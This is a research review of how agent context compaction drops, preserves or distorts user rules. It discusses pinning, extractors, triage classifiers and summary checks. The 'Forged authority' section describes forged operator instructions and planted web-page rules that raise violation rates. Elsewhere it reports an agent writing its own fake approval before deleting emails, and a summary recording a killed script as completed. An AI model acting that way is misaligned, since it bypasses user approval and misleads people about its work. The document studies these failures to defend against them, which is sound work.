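A summary that drops rules can drop obsolete ones too, but a pinned rule stays until the harness removes it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* describes a test in which users changed a rule partway through a conversation while the software kept prepending the old version. The models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases (74.3 per cent). When the software updated its list, the models never followed the old rule, and 34 of 35 responses were right. The test was small, but the effect of the outdated rule was large enough to worry about.

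Models sometimes keep following a withdrawn instruction even without a pinned copy. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to write short Python programs with extra requirements, such as always defining a certain empty helper function, and then withdrew one of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still followed the withdrawn requirement in 1 per cent of cases when there had been two requirements and in 40 per cent when there had been eight. Two stronger models never did in about 600 runs each, so the problem may mainly affect agents that run on small models.

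Zhu's remedy is a ledger that keeps each withdrawn requirement as a "tombstone", a record that is no longer in force. Adding a sentence saying that the requirement had been withdrawn lowered the rate of this mistake from 13.5 to 8.7 per cent, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect. Writing a new specification from the ledger, with only the requirements still in force, lowered the rate to zero. However, scores fell by 3.4 points, and the share of programs that the checker couldn't parse rose from 0.2 to 6 per cent.

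The simplest case for an agent is a user who lifts the rule entirely by saying "OK, delete them all now." A harder case is "go ahead with the newsletters", which lifts it for only some messages. The harness can store both sentences in order and leave the model to combine them, or it can rewrite the rule as "don't delete anything except newsletters until I confirm", which could introduce a mistake. Chen and Santos-Grueiro don't test either case, although a user giving permission is probably the most common way that a rule to wait for permission ends.

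Keeping an obsolete permission is worse than keeping an obsolete prohibition, which is usually just annoying, because the agent goes on doing something the user has since forbidden. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) cites research in which an agent's memory dropped the withdrawal of a permission, so the permission stayed in effect. A harness that pins "you may archive without asking" must therefore catch "stop doing that" at least as reliably.

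The same paper covers group chats, where more than one person gives the agent instructions. It bases a speaker's right to release the agent from a commitment on their relation to that commitment. If Anna asks the agent not to share her draft, Ben can't release it from that request, even if he is senior to her. A harness could apply this test using the source field in the pinned record.

### Conflicts and long lists

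If two pinned rules contradict each other, re-inserting both after compaction preserves the conflict. For example, an administrator might pin "never email anyone outside the company", and a user might later pin "always copy our outside lawyer on contracts". The harness could rank the sources and insert only the rule from the higher-ranked one, but if it inserts both, the model has to choose. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, a 2026 study of contradictory instructions in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, cites evidence that models don't reliably follow formal rankings of instructions and respond more to signs of authority or expertise in the wording.

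Models can also have trouble following several rules at once, even when the rules don't contradict each other. In a small test in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, models satisfied two rules at once in 26 of 34 valid responses.

A list of pinned rules keeps growing if nobody prunes it. The extra tokens matter little, since a hundred rules of 47 tokens come to 4,700, but models follow longer lists less reliably, at least in tests where they have to satisfy the whole list in one response. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored published results for 24 model configurations. They followed between 92 and 100 per cent of the instructions when given 10, but between 7 and 69 per cent when given 500. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), compliance declined from the second rule on, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the list up to 128. *Prompt Design at Scale*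 (2026), which asked for short essays under 10 to 160 rules, found a similar decline, and in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) nearly all models got distinctly worse above 15 rules.

Yet Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others and got no violations in 60 runs. The results probably differ because Chen's extra rules were distractors, so the agent only had to notice the one that applied to the request, whereas an essay with 160 rules has to satisfy all of them at once. Most prohibitions like "don't email outsiders" don't apply at any given step, so a safety list probably resembles Chen's test more than the essays, though a test with 15 distractors is weak evidence about a list of 200. Storing each rule's scope helps because the harness can then leave out rules for tools the agent doesn't have.

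### Forged authority

Pinning did not fully protect against a forged instruction in the recent part of the context. When Chen added one that claimed the operator's authority to change the rules, the violation rate rose from 0 to 17 per cent. When a false notice that the rules had been withdrawn arrived in a tool result and then went through the summary, the rate was only 2 per cent.

Chen then labelled the pinned rules as operator rules that nothing in the conversation could change. The violation rate fell to 10 per cent. With 60 runs per condition, that is about 6 violations instead of 10, so even this partial benefit could be chance.

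Chen explains that the model sees the genuine rule, the label and the forgery as text in the same stream, so it can only judge which is more convincing. A real rule change from the operator would look much like the forgery, so training a model to ignore all such messages would make it ignore real updates too. Chen concludes that the operator's authority needs a channel outside the text, and calls this the central open problem for pinning.

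A harness can already distinguish between messages from the user's keyboard, an administrator's settings page and a website, so it can let only the first two change the list of pinned rules. This restriction matters for additions too, because if a harness pins anything that looks like a rule, an attacker can put an instruction on a web page and have it re-inserted after every compaction for the rest of the session.

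Protecting the list doesn't stop the model from being misled by a forgery elsewhere in its context. To prevent that, the harness would have to check the agent's actions against the list, which Santos-Grueiro's later version recommends for rules that software can evaluate. A limit on spending or on email recipients is easy to check in code. So is "don't delete anything until I confirm", if the harness blocks the delete command until the user presses a button. A rule such as "don't promise customers anything we can't deliver" gives a program nothing definite to test, so the pinned sentence is still the main protection for rules like that.

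## Which user instructions survive a summary, August 2026

Chen's rules were plainly worded and came at a known place in a short session, but real users phrase their rules in many ways and add them at any point. In a paper from August 2026, revised in October, Wang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They began by re-creating Yue's inbox.

### The inbox experiment

The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The 460 emails in the mailbox, most of them from the public archive of the energy company Enron, totaled about 157,000 tokens. The harness compacted the history when it passed 100,000 tokens, so the agent couldn't read the whole inbox without a compaction.

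A script played the user. Before compaction, it told the agent to keep going and reported how many messages were left to list, because in earlier trials the agent had decided too soon that it was finished. The script never approved a deletion, so any deletion broke the rule. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the compaction and continued each five times, with a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going" or "Continue". They repeated these 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first message after the summary.

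The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the rule was missing from the summary. When the rule was restated, the agent deleted mail in 13 continuations.

The drop from 30 deletions to 13 is good evidence that the missing rule caused many of them, because the two sets of continuations start from the same mailbox and summaries and differ only in the reminder. The exact rates are less certain. Five continuations share each summary, so six bad summaries could account for all 30 deletions.

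The finding of no deletions before compaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from 20 separate histories. An agent that deleted mail in one session out of ten would get through 20 sessions without a deletion about 12 per cent of the time. The agent was also at an earlier stage of the job before compaction. The experiment did not continue an uncompacted copy past the same point, so the later stage of the work, rather than compaction, may have caused some of the later deletions.

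In 13 failures, the agent broke the rule even with a reminder. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule, but they were mostly newer models and had to make only one tool call. Here the rule appeared once, and the agent could then work through many more emails.

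### What the CONPACT suite contains

Wang and colleagues built a test suite to find out which kinds of instruction a summary tends to keep, since one rule in one inbox is too little evidence. The suite, called CONPACT (COMPINT in the first version of the paper), contains 15 handwritten rules, three for each of five types.

| Type | What it governs | Example from the suite, shortened |
|---|---|---|
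| Action | What the agent may do | Show me each command and wait for my go-ahead |
| Information | What the agent may read, reveal or pass on | Don't open files in the confidential folder |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Reply only in bullet points |

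The researchers inserted these rules into existing histories from three settings. WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, represents long chats with many requests. Hermes Agent provides records of an agent using tools, and OpenResearcher provides long research jobs that begin with a single user question.

Most chats and tool sessions are much shorter than 100,000 tokens, so the researchers used a program to join several together. It starts with one conversation and repeatedly adds the unused one closest in topic to the text so far. The research jobs were already long enough. The researchers put each of the 15 rules into 50 histories, for a total of 750 test cases per condition at 100,000 tokens. They also varied how strongly and explicitly they worded each rule and where they placed it.

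A separate set has 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, where developers report bugs or request changes. It tests whether the results hold for rules that researchers didn't write.

### Retention, compliance and effective retention

Retention is the share of rules still present in a summary. GPT-5.4 judged whether each rule was present, with instructions to accept a paraphrase but not a vague resemblance. A person labelled 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed on all 50. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5 per cent of 1,985 summaries. This is a stronger check than Chen's, which had no human labels and less agreement between judges.

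Compliance is the share of test cases in which a model follows the rule. For example, when the rule is not to send messages on the user's behalf, the user asks the agent to email someone, and the agent complies if it writes a draft and stops. In the main test, the model picks its next step from a multiple-choice list.

A model sometimes complies by accident, since it may give a mountain's height in metres without any rule. Effective retention corrects for this. It expresses the gain in compliance after compaction as a share of the largest gain the rule could produce:

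$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{K_{\text{comp}} - K_{\text{none}}}{K_{\text{ub}} - K_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $K_{\text{none}}$ is compliance with the full history and no rule, $K_{\text{comp}}$ is compliance with the compacted history, and $K_{\text{ub}}$ is compliance when the researchers append the rule after compaction. In one test on Hermes Agent histories, gpt-oss-120b complied in 46.1 per cent of cases with no rule, 58.5 per cent after compaction and 98.3 per cent with the rule appended. Effective retention is therefore

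$$\frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{12.4}{52.2} \approx 23.8\%.$$

With the compacted history, the rule had about a quarter of its possible effect. The other two models in the table acted on summaries from the same compactor.

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the full history and no rule | 46.1% | 44.5% | 37.9% |
| Compliance with the full history and the rule | 65.1% | 45.7% | 39.3% |
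| Compliance with the compacted history | 58.5% | 59.8% | 45.8% |
| Compliance with the rule appended after compaction | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Effective retention | 23.8% | 27.6% | 12.8% |

The row for the full history and the rule helps show whether length alone weakens a rule. A rule within 100,000 tokens of history raised compliance by 19 points for gpt-oss-120b, but by little more than one point for the two smaller models. All three followed the rule almost perfectly when it came right after a short summary. For small models, then, compacting the history and appending the rule works much better than leaving the history alone.

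A weakness of effective retention is that $K_{\text{none}}$ comes from a long history and $K_{\text{comp}}$ from a short one. A model might comply more often with a short context for reasons unrelated to the rule, so compacted histories that never contained a rule would have been a cleaner baseline.

Multiple-choice answers might also differ from what an agent does, so the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b real tool definitions for six of the rules and let it respond freely. It complied in 27.8 per cent of cases with no rule, 31.8 per cent after compaction and 99.7 per cent with the rule appended, an effective retention of about 6 per cent. The multiple-choice figure for the same six rules is about 11 per cent, so that format doesn't seem to have exaggerated the loss. The 6 per cent is rough because it excludes free responses where the judge couldn't tell whether the model had complied.

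### How much the compactors kept

The compactors used very different methods and kept 17 per cent of the rules on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns retained 0 per cent, as did LLMLingua-2, a token-level compressor. The LLMLingua-2 result depends partly on the researchers capping its output at 500 tokens, about the length of the written summaries. With its default settings, it would have produced more than 10,000 tokens and might have kept more of the rules.

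Summaries written by a model did better but were inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the test, kept 98 per cent of the rules in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst. A developer who tested it only on the favourable kind of history would wrongly conclude that it reliably keeps rules. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent (36 of 126) of the constraints from GitHub issues.

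Retention might be low because the prompt doesn't ask the compactor for rules. Wang and colleagues could test this because only one of their two main prompts asks for them. Anthropic's default prompt asks for things such as the current state and the next steps, but not for constraints. The other prompt, which comes from the pi-mono project and is used by OpenClaw, requires a "Constraints & Preferences" section and tells the model to include any that the user mentioned.

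With gpt-oss-120b as the compactor, the pi-mono prompt kept 24 to 38 per cent of the rules in the tool-use histories, depending on the wording, compared with 9 to 24 per cent for Anthropic's prompt. In the long chats, the pi-mono prompt kept none and Anthropic's kept 1.3 per cent. So if OpenClaw already used the pi-mono prompt in February, Yue's agent may have lost her instruction despite the prompt's explicit request to keep it.

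The researchers then added two sentences to Anthropic's prompt, telling the compactor to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses and to state each one explicitly. In the long chats, the share of constraints kept in the summary rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Any developer could add similar sentences today. However, the summaries still omitted more than 60 per cent of the constraints, so the lack of an explicit request explains only part of the loss.

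### Length and position

Another possible explanation was that compactors drop short passages from early in the history, whatever their content. The results on length and position support this.

Summaries hardly grow with the history. When the input went from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b's summaries of tool-use histories grew from an average of 672 tokens to 857 with Anthropic's prompt. Qwen3-30B's summaries of chats got shorter, from 451 to 377 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the average compaction shrank the history by a factor of 182. Longer histories lost more rules, probably because ten times as much material had to fit in about the same space.

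Position mattered as much. The table shows retention for gpt-oss-120b with the pi-mono prompt on tool-use histories.

| Place of the rule in the history | 100,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 36% | 59% |
| Middle | 57% | 70% |
| Bottom | 80% | 81% |

Rules stated early in the history probably survive less often because the harness puts the instruction to summarise right after the history, far from those rules. Halving the history halves that distance for a rule at the top but barely changes it for a rule at the bottom, which matches the gains in the table. Earlier research on finding facts in long texts found that facts in the middle were the hardest to find, but summaries most often lost rules at the top, where people tend to state them.

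Wang and colleagues suggest compacting earlier, while the history is short, but note that this uses up the space that compaction is meant to provide. The table suggests a further drawback, because an agent that compacts at 50,000 tokens does so about twice as often as one that compacts at 100,000. If a rule at the top has a 0.59 probability of surviving each compaction, its probability of surviving two is $0.59^2 \approx 0.35$, about the same as the 36 per cent for a single compaction at 100,000. Treating the two compactions as independent may be too pessimistic, but the benefit of compacting early is far from certain.

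### Repetition, emphasis and type

Repeating a rule helps it survive a summary. In the long chats, gpt-oss-120b's retention rose quickly between one and ten statements of the rule and levelled off at around 30. Few users, though, would say "don't delete anything" ten times.

Emphasis helps too, up to a point. The researchers compared mild with strict wording, and contextual with explicit wording, in the tool-use histories.

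| Wording of the rule | gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | gpt-oss-120b, pi-mono prompt | Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and contextual | 9.1% | 24.4% | 0.9% |
| Strict and contextual | 22.0% | 38.3% | 2.0% |
| Mild and explicit | 18.5% | 36.3% | 2.1% |
| Strict and explicit | 24.1% | 37.1% | 2.5% |

Rewording a hint as a firm instruction can roughly double the chance that gpt-oss-120b keeps it under Anthropic's prompt. Making it both strict and explicit adds little more. Qwen3-30B kept 2.5 per cent of the rules with the best wording. The choice of compactor therefore mattered far more than the user's wording, and users rarely know which model writes their summaries.

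Summaries kept process rules least often. Preferences were usually among the best kept. Averaged over the three settings, gpt-oss-120b with the pi-mono prompt kept them 36 per cent of the time, the highest average for any type with any compactor. The ranking did not always hold. In the tool-use histories, the same compactor kept information rules slightly more often than preferences (53 against 51 per cent), and action rules were sometimes kept as rarely as process rules. Each type had only three rules, so one awkwardly worded rule could noticeably shift a type's average.

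The result for process rules seems to count against the task-continuity hypothesis, under which summaries would keep rules about how to do the next step more often than bare prohibitions. But the suite's process rules include restating every question before answering it, which no task requires, so a compactor that kept only what the task needed would also drop that rule. Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in real coding sessions, where summaries lost instructions about how to work, and about what not to do, more often than descriptions of what to build.

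### An extractor that reads only what the user writes

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the compactor away from the rules. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for standing rules and adds any it finds to a list outside the history. When the harness compacts, it attaches the list to the summary. This is a form of pinning in which a model finds the rules, so the user doesn't have to mark them.

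The small model receives the new message, the assistant's message just before it, and the current list. It needs the assistant's message to understand instructions such as "do that going forward", and it uses the list only to avoid duplicates. According to its prompt, most messages contain no rule. The main test is whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and the model should discard doubtful cases. For each rule it finds, it writes one sentence stating the rule and copies the supporting words from the message.

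The extractor kept 90.3 per cent of the rules in the long chats, 95.6 per cent in the tool-use histories and 95.1 per cent in the research jobs. Compliance was between 93 and 96 per cent with the extractor's list attached. The improved compaction prompt had kept only 37.6 per cent of the rules in the long chats with the better of its two models. The extractor probably does better because it reads one short message at a time, so the length of the history and the position of the rule no longer matter.

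The extractor is fast because it skips tool results and the model's own reasoning, which make up most of an agent's history. For 100,000 tokens, it took 0.03 seconds in the research jobs, which contain a single user message, and 0.45 seconds in the tool-use histories. The long chats took 12.93 seconds, but they average 257 user messages, or about 0.05 seconds per message. A compaction by gpt-oss-120b took about 24 seconds on average on the same server.

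The extractor retained an average of 88.2 per cent of action rules, its lowest rate for any type of instruction, against 97.1 per cent of preferences. In the long chats, it missed about one action rule in six. Action rules include waiting for approval and not sending messages, so missing them could do the most harm.

The extractor might even have missed Yue's rule. She attached "don't action until I tell you to" to a request about one inbox, and the extractor's prompt excludes instructions that belong only to the current task. It is debatable whether her rule would still apply after an unrelated question, and the model is supposed to discard debatable cases. The inbox experiment compared the plain summary with a reminder the researchers wrote themselves, so it doesn't show whether the extractor would have caught the rule.

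The extractor reads only user messages, so it misses any rule in a company policy that the agent opened as a file, but it also excludes forged rules from web pages.

### False positives and rules that change

Wang and colleagues report how many of the planted rules the extractor found, but not how often it recorded something that wasn't a standing rule. A model that copied every user message into the list would score close to 100 per cent on their measure. The instructions to expect nothing and discard doubtful cases should keep false positives down. But even at a 2 per cent error rate, a chat with 257 user messages would produce about five false rules, and the harness would re-insert all of them after every compaction.

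As with obsolete rules, a false permission would do more harm than a false prohibition. One of the suite's action rules is "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands or making changes", and a user might say something very similar about a single folder of temporary files. If the extractor recorded that as a standing rule, it would remove a protection for the rest of the session, and more reliably than any summary would. Counting the list entries for each history and having a person check a sample would have shown how large the problem is.

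The extractor also has no step for removing a rule. *StateWise* (2026), which proposes training a model to track rules as they change, gives an example. A user asks for a summary in bullet points, then asks for fewer than a hundred words, then asks to drop the bullets. The user asks about something else, then returns to the summary, expecting the word limit to hold and the bullets to be gone. An append-only list would still contain the bullet rule. The extractor might add a contradictory rule against bullets, or it might treat "drop the bullets" as a one-off correction and add nothing.

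An outdated list of rules can be worse than no list. In the test of changed rules in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, re-inserting the old rule misled the models in most cases, but they followed it in only 1 of 35 cases when they had just the conversation. The danger is probably greater after a compaction, because the summary may have dropped the message in which the user changed the rule, leaving only the old version in the context.

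The extractor already runs on every user message, so it could also mark lifted rules, as in the pinning algorithm above. It would have to do so at once, because Zhu found that a small model could go back to following a requirement as soon as the user withdrew it. But the extractor could also remove the wrong rule. For example, it might mistake "yes, that looks right" for permission to start deleting mail and remove the rule against it. The harness could ask the user to confirm before removing rules of that kind.

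### How far the results extend

The inserted rules were probably retained less often than real ones would be, because they were added to existing histories in which the assistant's replies had been generated without them. A history might contain "reply only in bullet points" followed by dozens of replies in paragraphs, with no complaint from the user. A compactor could reasonably treat that rule as lapsed. In a real session, the agent would usually have followed the rule for a while, or the user would have objected.

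Stitching has a similar effect in the chats. A rule from one conversation is followed by other users' requests from different conversations, so a compactor might treat it as part of a finished topic. This may be one reason why retention was lowest in WildChat. It can't be the only reason, because the research jobs at 100,000 tokens needed no stitching, and there, with Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4 per cent of the rules and Qwen3-30B kept 1.1 per cent. gpt-oss-120b had also generated those research jobs, so an unfamiliar style doesn't explain its poor result.

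The choice of compactors, the models that wrote the summaries, limits the results more. Apart from GPT-5.4-mini, they were open-weight models much smaller or older than those in leading coding agents. GPT-5.4-mini faced a harder test, with histories of 220,000 tokens, but only 300 cases per setting. That experiment cost about 800 dollars, and the researchers considered tests at the million-token windows of larger models too expensive. The 17 per cent average is therefore a poor estimate for an agent running on a current flagship model. GPT-5.4-mini's 98 per cent in one setting suggests that a stronger compactor can keep nearly every rule, but it scored only 6.7 per cent in another, so strength alone may not make a compactor dependable.

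## Repeated compaction of rule files and compactors that sort or check content

Wang and colleagues compacted each history once, and Chen tested up to four rounds, but an agent on a long job can go through twenty or more. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted the instruction files of real agents five times in a row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 per cent of the safety rules after one round and 10 per cent after five, a drop they call the Compaction Cliff.

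### Five rounds on twenty configurations

The files came from public GitHub repositories, where developers store instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 396,934 files and drew 50 agent configurations from them, which contained 622 safety rules and 2,257 procedures such as build commands. The five-round test used 20 of these configurations.

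In each round, the model had to halve the text while keeping "every safety rule and procedural command verbatim", so five rounds left about 3 per cent of the original. A program counted a rule as preserved if it found the rule's key words in the output.

This test is lenient. Two people labelled a sample of 100 results and agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time on whether a rule was preserved or lost, but their joint verdict matched the program's only 79 per cent of the time. They usually differed from the program over rules that had kept their key words but lost an important qualifier.

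Cutting each output off at the token limit before scoring it also lowered the figures, because a model that wrote too much lost any rules near the end. An agent product would normally keep the whole summary. For comparison, Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions kept 81 per cent of users' constraints after one compaction.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the first round. In its results, four language models kept 45 to 53 per cent of the rules at half length, but its limitations section gives 19 to 42 per cent. Only two of the four models went through all five rounds.

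### What a constant loss would predict

If every round kept 53 per cent of the remaining rules, the share left after five would be

$$0.53^5 \approx 0.04.$$

The reported 10 per cent is more than twice that. In each later round, the model must have kept about 66 per cent of the remaining rules on average, since $(0.10/0.53)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$.

The most likely reason is that some rules are easier to keep than others, so the first round removes mostly fragile ones. For example, if a fifth of the rules had an 85 per cent chance of surviving each round and the rest had a 45 per cent chance, 53 per cent would survive one round and about 10 per cent would survive five. These figures are only illustrative, and the evidence for this explanation is thin. Twenty configurations contain roughly 250 rules, so the gap between 4 and 10 per cent is about 15 rules.

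Most of the decline could come from the shrinking length, and little from the repetition. When Sonnet compressed the files in a single step, it kept 39 per cent of the rules at a quarter of the original length and 24 per cent at a tenth. Extending that trend to a thirty-second of the length gives roughly 10 per cent. Rules make up 12.3 per cent of the lines in such files, so if they are of average length, even a compactor that kept only rules could fit just about a quarter of them into the final text.

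An agent's summary stays about the same length as new history arrives, rather than halving with each compaction. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md file, so that file avoids repeated compaction. The Compaction Cliff is therefore a warning about rules that nothing reloads, and its percentages don't predict what a typical session loses.

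### Sorting lines with Knowledge Triage

Zerhoudi and colleagues' remedy, Knowledge Triage, uses a classifier to assign each line one of five types before anything is shortened. The type determines how the compactor treats the line.

| Type | Share of lines | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 12.3% | Never prescribe contraindicated drugs | Keep word for word |
| Procedure | 28.7% | Run the tests before merging | Keep word for word |
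| Belief | 31.4% | The backend uses HTTPS | Shorten |
| Preference | 14.2% | Use two-space indentation | Shorten |
| Past event | 13.4% | Refactored the login module yesterday | Replace with a placeholder |

The default classifier, SafetyMargin, estimates how much more dangerous the agent would become without the line:

$$\text{margin}(i) = \max_{a}\big[P(\text{unsafe} \mid a, K \setminus \{i\}) - P(\text{unsafe} \mid a, K)\big]$$

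Here $K$ is the full set of lines, $i$ is the line in question and $a$ is an action the agent might take. GPT-5.4-mini estimates the margin in one call, and a line that scores above 0.5 counts as a constraint. A line can be a constraint without containing "never" or "must not". For example, without the line "the patient is allergic to penicillin", an agent could prescribe amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin.

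The classifier runs once on each line. At every compaction, the software first sets aside room for the constraints and procedures, then divides the rest among the other types. A program extracts the prohibition and its object from each constraint, checks that both are in the compacted text, and restores the original line if either is missing.

If the constraints and procedures don't fit, the software reports the result as unsafe. The system then has to allow more tokens, accept the loss or split the material into parts. If it splits the material, it copies each rule into every part the rule covers. On 200 configurations, splitting by section heading alone separated a rule from something it governed in 40 per cent of cases. Copying the rules prevented this and made the text 14.5 per cent longer on average.

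### Results and classification errors

The table shows the share of rules kept after one compaction of the 20 configurations. MaRS-FL is the researchers' reconstruction of an earlier system that ranks all lines by a single measure of usefulness.

| Length after compaction | Sonnet 4.6 | MaRS-FL | Knowledge Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 24% | 43% | 80% |

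Knowledge Triage necessarily scores 100 per cent, because it keeps the lines that its classifier labels as constraints and the score counts only those lines. MaRS-FL does almost as well at half length, so treating each type separately helps only when space is tight.

Knowledge Triage reportedly kept 96 per cent of the rules after five rounds. That is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent it kept when the text was cut to a tenth of its length, since a text halved five times should be much shorter still. Its output may have stopped shrinking once only protected lines were left. If so, the five-round comparison with Sonnet is between texts of different lengths.

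The protection depends on the classifier. A simpler version that asks GPT-5.4-mini directly for each line's type missed 12 per cent of the constraints in 200 lines labelled by a human. Of the lines it labelled as constraints, 23 per cent were something else, and these take up room that real rules may need.

Errors were more common when a rule was phrased as a statement of fact. In a test of 50 safety rules, each written in four grammatical forms, the simpler version recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62 per cent of those phrased as statements. SafetyMargin recognised 90 per cent of the statements but did 4 to 10 points worse on the other forms. About half of 564 safety sentences from US drug labels were plain statements, so this weakness matters in medicine.

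Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether agents behaved better with the sorted text. In the medical test, an agent had to decide whether to refuse or go ahead in 200 scenarios involving drug warnings. In the retail and airline tests, it served simulated customers under a company policy.

| Test | Full policy | Only the start of the policy | Sonnet 4.6 summary | Knowledge Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
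| Medical | 96.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Retail | 28.6% | 29.2% | Not tested | 37.7% |
| Airline | 34.2% | 15.4% | Not tested | 26.5% |

Knowledge Triage beat Sonnet's summary in the medical test, but so did keeping only the start of the text. In the retail test, its version of the policy had 1,136 tokens and the truncated version had 669, so some of its lead may come from the extra text. The airline result is better evidence, because it won by 11 points with slightly fewer tokens. All three tests used a policy that had been compacted once, so they don't show how an agent behaves after five compactions.

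### A killed process that a summary reported as finished

A summary can keep a line and still describe it incorrectly. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports a Claude Code session on 11 July 2026 in which a script sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two queries printed results in the terminal, but a timeout killed the script before it could save them. The script ended with exit code 143, which indicates that the system terminated it.

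The harness compacted the session, and the summary listed the first two queries as completed, with their results. A new session on a different model version, the user, and a separate chat assistant the user was working with all treated this as fact. The user later opened the output file and found 11 failed queries and no successful ones. The account doesn't explain how a script that had saved nothing could leave a record of 11 failures, so another run may have written the file.

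This is one incident from one user. The account lists three similar failures from the same two days, but they don't clearly involve compaction. In one, the agent reported that a database was working when it had not been updating for twenty days.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives broader support. It tests compactors on tasks that agents complete without compaction, and with the best compactor the agent reached a correct result 68.5 per cent of the time. In one case, all twelve compacted contexts kept the central fact, but how certain they made it look separated the runs that succeeded quickly from those that exhausted their limits.

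The same kind of error could turn "waiting for the user's approval" into "approved", and pinning the rule would not remove the false approval. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends storing each command's exit code with its output and marking the results of failed commands as unconfirmed. For approvals, a harness could check the summary against the messages the user typed.

### Checking a summary against its sources or the agent's next steps

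Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, check where each statement in a summary came from. They analysed 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compaction prompt produced on AppWorld tasks. A judge model found that 67.7 per cent of the open to-do items had no source in either the tool outputs or the previous summary. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the mistaken action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 of those 29 the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request.

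In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted that line instead of changing the answer to "no". Min and Chen's method deletes summary entries that have no source before the agent sees the summary. With this method, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

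The method would not have caught the killed process, because the two results did appear in a tool output. It could also remove standing rules. User messages don't count as sources, since in these tests the user's only message stays in the context. In a harness that replaces user messages with the summary, an entry that restates a user's rule would look unsupported. Min and Chen acknowledge that longer conversations would need user messages as sources and that they haven't tested this. Even in their tests, the judge once deleted a restriction on who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered it from the original request, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three attempts.

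*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary against the agent's next steps. When the history reaches the threshold, the agent keeps working with the full history while the compactor writes a summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average. A judge then scores the summary on whether it would support the same plan and whether it includes the facts and constraints those steps relied on. If the score is below 7 out of 10, the system repairs the summary before using it.

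One failure that motivated Slipstream resembles a lost rule. An agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere", which broke the code. With the full history, the agent would have started testing next, so comparing its next steps with and without the summary could reveal the error.

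Slipstream improved task success by 1.3 to 8.8 points on coding and web research. Running the compactor in parallel without the judge gave almost no improvement, which is good evidence that the judge's check helps. But the agents used small models, the coding histories were only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at compaction, and the researchers didn't measure whether standing rules survived.

The check is probably weakest for prohibitions. On the coding tasks, 88 per cent of compaction errors first showed up within three steps, but those errors affected the work in progress. An agent that is still reading email may not mention or need the ban on deleting for hundreds of steps. A summary that omitted the ban would then be consistent with everything shown to the judge.

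### Evicting finished work and choosing when to compact

A harness can also avoid summarizing the user's words. In *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the agent marks its work as a series of episodes, either exploring or acting. When it starts to act, it lists the exploration it relies on. Once the history exceeds its budget, ordinary software removes the oldest finished actions first, since their effects are already saved in files. It removes exploration only after removing every action that relied on it.

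The system never removes user messages or the opening instructions. If it can't meet the budget without removing some of them, it reports the problem. Like observation masking, this protects every rule the user typed but not rules the agent read in a policy file. Withdrawn rules also stay, along with the messages that withdrew them.

*Beyond Compaction* reports that in its main test, GPT-5.4 solved 68.25 per cent of 89 terminal tasks in one session with a budget of 80,000 tokens, and 68.40 per cent when each task had a fresh session. Eviction therefore did little harm to ordinary work in this test, but the test didn't measure rule-following or compare eviction with summaries. The method also depends on the agent labelling its work correctly, and some agents explored too hastily or repeated themselves, possibly because the labelling confused them.

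*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes when the model writes its summary but, as usual, leaves the text to the model. At regular intervals, the paper's system, SelfCompact, asks the model to check its progress against a short list of conditions. The model compacts if it has finished a sub-task and continues if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. Without the list, some models compacted at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever did.

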